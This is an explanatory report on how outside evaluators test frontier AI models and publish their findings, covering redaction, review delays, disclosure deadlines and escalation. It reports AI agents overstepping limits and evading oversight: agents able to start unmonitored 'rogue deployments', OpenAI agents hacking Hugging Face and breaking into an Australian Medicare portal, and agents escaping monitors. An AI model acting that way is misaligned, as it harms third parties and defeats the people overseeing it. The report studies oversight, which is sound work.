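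There is a fair reason for such a rule, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a published report shouldn't rest on an informal remark. But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell the company what it has heard, and the company may then be able to guess who said it. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may approach. If anyone else contacts the assessors, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Its staff have a new reason to be careful, however, because the company recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over information they shared in an outside collaboration. All three have criticised the new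 terms.

Anthropic's arrangement is much freer on this point. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

Restrictions on access also affect publication, because an assessor can't report what it never saw. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, so critics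 understandably expect more than a first step.

Redaction terms can be simpler when the research doesn't touch a company's secrets so directly. In 2026 Anthropic let three groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, study how people use its models. They used an Anthropic tool to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing the raw text. Anthropic limited its review of their papers to users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Accuracy is the loosest of these criteria, since a company can dispute an interpretation by calling it an error. As in Meta's election study, the company held the raw records, but Anthropic released the aggregate data from each project to the public, so other researchers can check at least the later steps of the analysis.

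### Delay

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published a limit on how long it may take to review an evaluator's report. Without a deadline, a company's right to redact a report can also let it delay publication, because the evaluator can't publish until the company has decided what to remove. Even a short delay matters, since a sixty-day review, common in drug trials, would have taken up about two-fifths of the time between Anthropic's launches of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

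The two-year limit in OpenAI's 2025 excerpt doesn't solve this, because the model would probably be obsolete by then and the limit doesn't cover trade secrets. When the duty of secrecy ends, the evaluator can speak, but other researchers still don't get the model or the documents, as they would get a telescope's data after its exclusive year.

The evaluators, by contrast, face deadlines. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and Apollo has four months for its whole project. Unlike a team using the Webb telescope, an evaluator loses working time if the company it is assessing is slow to produce documents.

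The final review can be quick. METR sent the four companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report* a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date, and told them that this was notice and not a request for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information that the companies supplied. Redactions were a separate matter and may well need longer, but once both sides have settled them, a week seems to be enough for the companies to find factual errors.

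No known agreement stops the developer from publishing first. OpenAI has included summaries of outside evaluations in its own system cards, so many readers first see an evaluator's results in the company's words on launch day. Releasing results by then makes sense because people deciding whether to use a model should have them. The evaluator's full report may come out the same day or later, after the first news stories. Meta's academic partners had similar trouble with the company's statement about the election study.

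### What evaluators have asked for

Evaluators have asked mainly for freedom to publish and hardly at all for protection from one another. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, wrote a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It binds only developers that agree to it.

In September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, they asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Besides suing, a developer can retaliate against an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluators back, and no published contract is known to promise a second visit.

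On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the last request, and OpenAI's terms for Apollo partly meet it. But Apollo can't hold substantive private conversations with employees whom OpenAI has not approved. Apollo has also published principles, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes as a framework for publicly reported assessments that each test a specific claim. Apollo's two planned reports on OpenAI follow that pattern.

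"Timely" is vague, probably on purpose, because a report full of security flaws should take longer to review than an ordinary capability test. The vagueness favours whoever is in less of a hurry. That is often the developer, since a developer that has just launched a model rarely gains from a critical report coming out sooner.

Evaluators have responded to the fear of leaks by tightening security. METR (2026) describes automated systems that follow up on security alerts left unresolved for twelve hours, regular advice from outside specialists, and security tests and audits at least once a year. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's team inside the company. This makes a leak to a rival less likely, but it weakens internal as well as external review, because METR's other experts can't check the team's analysis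 before it is published.

Even an evaluator with strong publication rights may write cautiously if the company it is assessing pays its salaries. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of its work, but thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations.

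### Pledges, codes and laws

President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, Reuters reports. It isn't legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of keeping this promise, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could probably also keep the promise while keeping the evaluator's report private.

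The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about publication delays. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. In the chapter on safety and security, however, companies promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model and publish what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the finding, unless more time is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure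 would materially increase the danger.

Thirty business days is about six weeks, within the range that drug sponsors commonly get. The limit appears in the code's section on monitoring models already on the market, so it helps outsiders who test a released model far more clearly than embedded teams that have read internal documents. A confidentiality agreement may also stop an evaluator from publishing even if the flaw-reporting procedure does not. Still, the code shows that a developer can accept a fixed maximum and an exception for dangerous findings in the same clause. Neither company's published terms for embedded teams offer as much.

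American legislators have concentrated on who may evaluate AI models and how often. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main measures. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits covering their assessments of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets organisations apply to the state for official status as independent verifiers, but doesn't require developers to hire one. At the federal level, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

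None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues describe in these three measures gives evaluators a right to publish or limits how long a developer may spend on review. This omission matters most in Illinois, where the audits are compulsory. An auditor can satisfy a legal duty to audit by reporting to the company or to an official, and the public may learn only that the audit took place. Legislators have set publication deadlines before, as in the 2007 US law on clinical trials.

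None of these pledges and laws, nor the companies' own agreements, is known to give an evaluator an exclusive window or to bar the developer from publishing first. Anthropic is not known to have promised METR that it will remain the only organisation in the top tier, and it was already in talks with others, including Hugging Face, when it announced the tiers. OpenAI gave its four assessors different subjects, so one is unlikely to scoop another. But Apollo's published terms would not entitle Apollo to finish first if OpenAI asked a fifth organisation to repeat its work.

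## Finished AI evaluations: time taken and evidence withheld

An evaluator's contract sets what a developer may remove from a report, but readers can see how the developer uses that power only after the work is finished. Four evaluations that METR completed in 2026 give some indication. METR lost time and evidence even though it wasn't racing anyone, as no other outside group is known to have had the same material at the time.

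| Evaluation | METR's access | Publication | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | About nine weeks after access ended |
| Investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, with Redwood Research | Six days over three visits, between mid-July and late August 2026 | By 31 August 2026 | At most seven weeks after the events studied |
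| Assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | One week after access ended |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | By October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | Seven to eleven weeks after the risk report |

Of the finished evaluations, METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took the least time to publish and had the most evidence redacted.

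### Four developers, one report

METR ran the pilot to find out whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

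After the month of access, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts about it METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The courtesy draft took up only the last of the nine weeks. The other eight presumably went to writing and approvals. Four companies had to approve the facts about themselves, so the slowest could hold up the others.

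METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, so its description of agents in mid-March was already becoming outdated when it appeared on 19 May. The delay does less harm than it would to a one-off study, because METR designed the exercise to be repeatable and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and readers would not have learned that it left. This "silent exit" option weakens the report even though the four named companies stayed. If five companies joined such an exercise and the one with the weakest safeguards withdrew after reading its private report, the public would see four companies that look fairly good and not know there was a fifth. Drug companies could similarly hide unwelcome trials until journals began to require registration.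 METR could prevent this by naming the participants on the first day, but some might then refuse to take part. METR says it offered the exit partly to keep its working relationships with the companies strong.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR said it had noted in the text every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also admitted that some interesting details supporting its key claims had been removed without a note, because it flagged only redactions of material it judged highly relevant. Readers who accept METR's conclusions on its assurance still can't judge how strongly the evidence supports them.

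METR chose to leave out some of the missing material. It dropped unflattering claims that it could neither solidly defend nor connect closely to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Dropping weak claims is ordinary editing, though it is unclear whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, since legislators and customers would want to know which company's agents are the least well guarded. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, and METR's own account of its choices supports that.

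A head start over other researchers would have changed none of this, because nobody else had the four companies' data. A deadline for approvals might have brought the report out sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They tried to independently understand the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, as they explain in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

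The researchers had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six. According to Reuters, the work took three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

There is no evidence that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose. A company sorting through the logs of a multi-day hack could easily miss some, and the researchers praised the access it eventually gave them. But they got the material because they noticed it was missing. Spotting such gaps is much harder for an outsider than for the engineers who built the logging system. Meta's academic partners had a similar problem when they asked for data on who followed whom.

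METR had already published an article on 28 July about what outside investigators should ask after such an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. Even so, six days is short. A METR employee and a Redwood employee got three weeks to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring system, a narrower job than reconstructing what a large group of agents did and why.

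OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR said the company had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Most readers won't study the details of an incident report, and they judge the incident's seriousness largely from the report's emphasis and tone. Outsiders may be able to check a date that a company corrected, but they can't tell if it persuaded researchers to move a worrying finding from the opening to the eighth page unless the researchers publish the earlier draft or a list of the changes.

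The researchers stood by their findings, but they worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledged that this worry shaped their decisions while drafting, editing and redacting. It was a reasonable worry, because OpenAI had no duty to let them in. An investigator with legal powers, like the EU regulators who can order a platform to share data, would have less reason to consider how companies might react to a report.

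Outsiders can't check the report against the transcripts, which remain with OpenAI. Hugging Face presumably has its own logs of the attack, so this investigation, unlike METR's others, has a second body of evidence that the developer doesn't control. Those logs would show what the agents did to Hugging Face's systems but little of the agents' reasoning.

Exclusive access would have been a poor remedy here. The researchers were short of time and documents, and the public had an urgent interest in what had happened. Having a second team read the same transcripts at the same time would have been more useful than promising to exclude other teams.

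### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed of the four. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do AI research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

METR based its main estimate on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It compared how fast the scores of successive Claude models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in 23 months at the old pace, with a plausible range of 18 to 34 months.

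A ratio like this depends heavily on the old pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If the early years were unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points, the ratio falls to about 1.5. METR named this as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration. Another is that the index measures tasks a computer can easily grade, and progress on those may be faster than on messier work. METR therefore gave a looser overall estimate of about twice the old pace, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times.

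Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, a company that doubled its pace would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic identified to METR only by codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, before METR arrived. It finished Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, so it completed about two models during METR's study. At three models in four months, a year-long exclusive window like the one Webb telescope users get would have covered about nine models.

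Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it launched Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it included the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders working from public data could therefore make no mistakes and still reach a different conclusion from METR.

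METR gave Anthropic a private report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text, METR also printed a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

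Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, which METR replaced with a summary. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR that it judged too sensitive to share, and the staff interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

The published evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence METR relied on. It includes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic did not release the stronger evidence on how training methods had improved.

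Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying.

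The roadmap argument is serious. If Anthropic had found that one change to its training accounted for much of its progress, publishing that would lead competitors to pursue the same change. The argument is a weaker reason for cutting the description of what METR had examined, unless the list of measurements would itself reveal something sensitive. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a redaction meant to avoid speeding up AI development also protects the company's lead. Nobody outside can separate the two motives without reading the redacted text.

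The argument also applies much less to someone who reads the full report in confidence. A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full text. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions to get the report, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress would have far more power than a British committee to compel an American company. Either body could leak the report, but giving it to a few legislators is much less risky than publishing it.

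Until then, the public has to trust METR more than METR thinks ideal, though there are some reasons to do so. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the evidence seems to have persuaded people inclined to doubt it. METR also disclosed that its own team disagreed. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he is hardly independent.

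METR's findings on bottlenecks deserve less confidence. It saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next year, but said its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. Another month of access might have changed it again. METR also relied on two Anthropic employees to collect data and carry out analysis. They were probably the best-informed people available, but this gave the company being assessed some influence over which numbers METR saw and how they were presented.

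More time or a second team would have helped METR more than protection from competitors. Only Anthropic could easily have published the result first, and it let METR go ahead while promising its own analysis in the following weeks.

Anthropic's agreement of 15 October, which limits redactions to narrow categories, did not cover this assessment. McCandlish said that the assessment began well before the embedding scheme and was separate from it, although the two overlapped for the last two weeks of METR's work. The heavy redactions of 5 November therefore can't show how Anthropic will apply the newer, stricter limits. METR's first substantial report under those terms will be a better test.

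### What the private version of a risk report changed

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviews them. A reviewer reads both the public version and a fuller one, and can tell readers whether the difference matters.

In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR had asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and five passages missing from the public version for the February 2026 report.

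METR's review of the August 2026 report was less favorable. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. In its review of 20 October, METR guessed that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz observed that METR questioned the method but affirmed the low risk.

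Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report this conclusion but could not publish the examples behind it.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of how an agent escaped notice could help someone else do the same, and real incidents may involve customers' data. Whatever the reason, the public cannot see the examples.

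Much the same happened with the report's section on automated research. METR read the public and private versions along with other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News. METR published that review on 5 November, the same day as its own assessment of the acceleration. In two sections of one report, the fuller evidence looked worse for Anthropic than the public version. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the 2025 review found the opposite, but they are a good reason to have an outsider read both versions every time.

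METR's review of the misalignment section appeared at least seven weeks after Anthropic published the risk report, and its review of the research section at least nine weeks after. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in the meantime, so customers were using a newer model before they could read METR's assessment of the company's account of its older ones. METR needed time to obtain private evidence and question staff, and a two-week review might have been worse. If METR had started on a draft, as it did in 2025, the review could have come out with the report.

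Other reviewers did not threaten METR's work here either. SecureBio was working on a different chapter, and a second group could have read the withheld examples and told the public whether METR had judged them fairly.

### Days before a launch

Evaluators who test a model before its release have far less time than METR had at Anthropic. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the figures that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked some of the results by hand. The list leaves out the many models for which nobody has stated a duration, so it may not be typical. Some of the entries are below.

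| Model and launch | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
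| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. The British institute had only three days with Opus 4.6. Among the recent models on the list, GPT-5 came closest to 20 business days. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch, but spent only three weeks on the evaluation.

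Some developers have given certain testers more time. OpenAI's outside testers began probing versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024 and continued until late June. Most of this work involved individual experts trying to make the model misbehave, which they can start doing on an unfinished version. Evaluators who have to build new experiments need a stable model and enough time.

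Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before a launch on 5 February. It expected to need significant time to develop its experiments, and it declined to give any formal assessment. The public therefore got no evidence from Apollo on that model, even though nobody had redacted anything. Apollo's decision was more useful than a hasty report would have been, because readers might have taken a few days of testing as assurance that the model was safe.

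A developer can also choose not to submit a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to the British institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week. The institute was testing Anthropic's models again by November, but the episode shows how much its access depends on the company's goodwill.

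Competition between developers explains much of the hurry before a launch. A developer that is late with a model loses customers, so it wants a short test, and its evaluators have to meet the same deadline. The biologists Hill and Stein studied could keep working and risk being scooped, but an evaluator can't delay the launch.

Giving one evaluator a head start over others would not delay the launch, and could leave each evaluator with less time. If a developer allowed four weeks before a launch and gave four evaluators exclusive turns, each would have one week with the model, whereas each would have all four weeks if they worked at the same time. Evaluators working at the same time could also compare results if the secrecy terms allowed it.

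Developers could give evaluators more time without launching later, because their own staff often start using a model weeks before launch. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks, or 30 business days. The version staff use may differ from the one customers get, so evaluators would need to repeat some tests at the end. But most of the slow work, such as building the experiments Apollo had no time for, could begin as soon as staff start using the model.

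## Dangers discovered before the report is out

Delaying disclosure can be dangerous when an evaluator finds that a company's AI agents can evade their monitors, because the agents keep running while she writes and the people they might harm have had no warning. An astronomer can withhold a discovery about a distant galaxy for a year without hurting anyone, but the evaluator's delay is harmless only if someone who can fix the problem already knows about it.

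Developers often fix a danger before the report is out. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left some helper agents unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Once the bug was fixed, waiting for the full report posed little risk to the public.

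Cases are harder when the company disputes the finding, is slow to fix the problem, or isn't the one in danger. Software security researchers have argued about such cases for years, and some of the most influential now settle them with a fixed disclosure date.

### How security researchers set deadlines

*Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), written by members of Google's security team, describes two ways researchers disclosed software flaws. Some told the software's maker privately and published the details only after the maker had dealt with the flaw. Others published the details immediately. Private disclosure protects users while the maker works on a fix, but without a deadline the maker can leave the flaw open for years. Coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline is a compromise between the two.

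Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in software from Google and other companies, first sends the maker a private, detailed technical report that includes the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team also told the public within about a week who had received a report, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. This let users know that a flaw existed without giving attackers technical details.

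Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published the details of a bug 90 days after reporting it to the maker, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

Until November the team waited 30 days after a fix came out before publishing, so that users had time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47 and published on day 77. Under the new rule the same flaw would become public on day 90. In 2028 it would become public on day 30, 17 days before the fix.

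Flaws that attackers are already using get a much shorter deadline of seven days. Keeping these flaws secret does little good, because the attackers already know about them and only the users don't.

Anthropic's models also find flaws in other people's software, and the company will shorten its disclosure deadlines for reports it sends on or after 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

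| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days |
| Extra wait once a fix exists | None | 30 days before full technical details |

If a maker doesn't answer, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. It will also negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to an internet protocol. Project Zero similarly allows rare extensions for hardware.

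Both organisations shortened their deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 0.5 percent chance each day of finding a flaw while its maker is still working on it. Over 90 days, their chance of finding it is about 36 percent. If AI raises the daily chance to 2 percent, they have about an 84 percent chance over 90 days and a 45 percent chance over 30, so a month of secrecy would be riskier than three months used to be.

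Publishing an unfixed flaw, however, almost guarantees that attackers will learn of it. The makers Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed flaws. They also feared having to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, and said some makers might stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers, the people who look after software, to burn out and give up.

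This objection is strongest for small volunteer projects, which can't hire more people when reports pile up. Anthropic says it will suggest a fix where possible and agree on a workable rate with a project's maintainers before sending a large batch. Project Zero has responded to the makers' concerns by phasing in the 30-day deadline. A short deadline reduces harm only if it gets makers to fix flaws sooner, and nobody will know whether 30 days does so until the new rules have been in place for a while.

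Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws deserve a shorter deadline. Project Zero argues that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. That is true, but the expected damage depends on both, so Anthropic has good reason to treat serious flaws as more urgent. Project Zero loses little by ignoring severity because it reports only flaws it considers substantial.

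A deadline also depends on the finder's willingness to enforce it. In November, Anthropic still had unpublished reports of serious flaws that were past its own 90-day limit, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company's policy for flaws in other people's software sets no deadline by default, though it reserves the right to publish in the public interest.

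### Where the comparison with AI fails

Project Zero can enforce its deadlines because it doesn't need the software maker's permission to publish. An evaluator inside an AI company usually has to settle redactions with the company before publishing. Anthropic will give the maintainers of other people's software 30 days to fix a serious flaw, but it is not known to have set itself a deadline for reviewing an evaluator's report. A full assessment contains many more secrets than a report on one bug, but the company could still accept a deadline for the urgent findings alone.

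Security researchers also commonly have a **safe harbour**, a promise that an organisation won't take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and within agreed limits. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer outside testers similar protection, against account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite this proposal and want contracts with embedded evaluators to include a safe harbour too.

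It's harder to say what counts as a fix for an AI model than for ordinary software, where a programmer can add a missing check and send out an update. If a model sometimes deceives its users, the tendency comes from its training, and an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line of code. The developer can train the model further, block certain requests, watch its agents more closely or withdraw it. Each of these may reduce the problem without eliminating it, so an evaluator may not be able to say on day 30 whether the flaw is fixed.

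Project Zero had a milder version of this problem. Software makers began to offer remedies such as temporarily disabling part of a program, and the team often argued with them over whether a flaw was fixed, so it stopped making publication depend on that. An evaluator could likewise publish on a set date and describe whatever protections the developer had put in place. This is less safe if the protections are weak and the report explains how to get past them.

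An AI flaw may also affect several companies' models. Developers use similar training methods, so a prompting method that bypasses one model's safeguards may work on its competitors' models. Telling only the developer whose model the evaluator tested would leave the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Anthropic's exception for flaws in internet protocols covers the nearest equivalent in software, since those flaws aren't confined to one maker's product either. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights anyone can download.

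A 30-day deadline borrowed from software security suits specific weaknesses, such as a gap in monitoring that lets an agent reach the open internet. It would make little sense for findings that reveal no flaw to fix or exploit, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

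The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

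About twelve weeks passed before OpenAI warned anyone in Australia. For nearly eight of those weeks, the company had apparently not recorded the breach, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure would have made no difference, though better monitoring of the agents could have. For the remaining four weeks, the company knew about the breach but had not warned Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and ordered an inquiry into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

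OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the agent had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file. Anyone else who found the weakness before September could have tried something worse. There is no sign that anybody did, so the known harms are the added risk and a good deal of lost trust.

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six cases that apparently didn't include the Australian breach. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying the technical details makes sense in such cases, because publishing them early could show attackers how to get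 in, but that risk doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support laws making breach reporting compulsory.

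No evaluator's embargo caused this delay. But if an evaluator working at OpenAI had seen the breach in the company's records in August, OpenAI could have redacted the portal's name from her report as non-public information. Australian officials would have learned nothing from her unless she had another way to warn them.

### Whom an evaluator can tell

Charnock and colleagues set out four ways for an embedded evaluator to escalate a serious finding to someone with more power to act.

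The contract can omit a formal procedure, as seems to have been the case in METR's pilot at Anthropic. The evaluator reports to the company, which responds as it normally would. Companies may agree to this more readily, and Anthropic's quick repair shows that it can work. But if the company ignores the finding, the evaluator has no other recourse under the contract.

The contract can instead name a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review the findings and oversee the response. This keeps a finding from getting stuck in the team whose work it criticises and adds little bureaucracy. But the officer works for the company and may play down bad news or lack the authority to stop something profitable.

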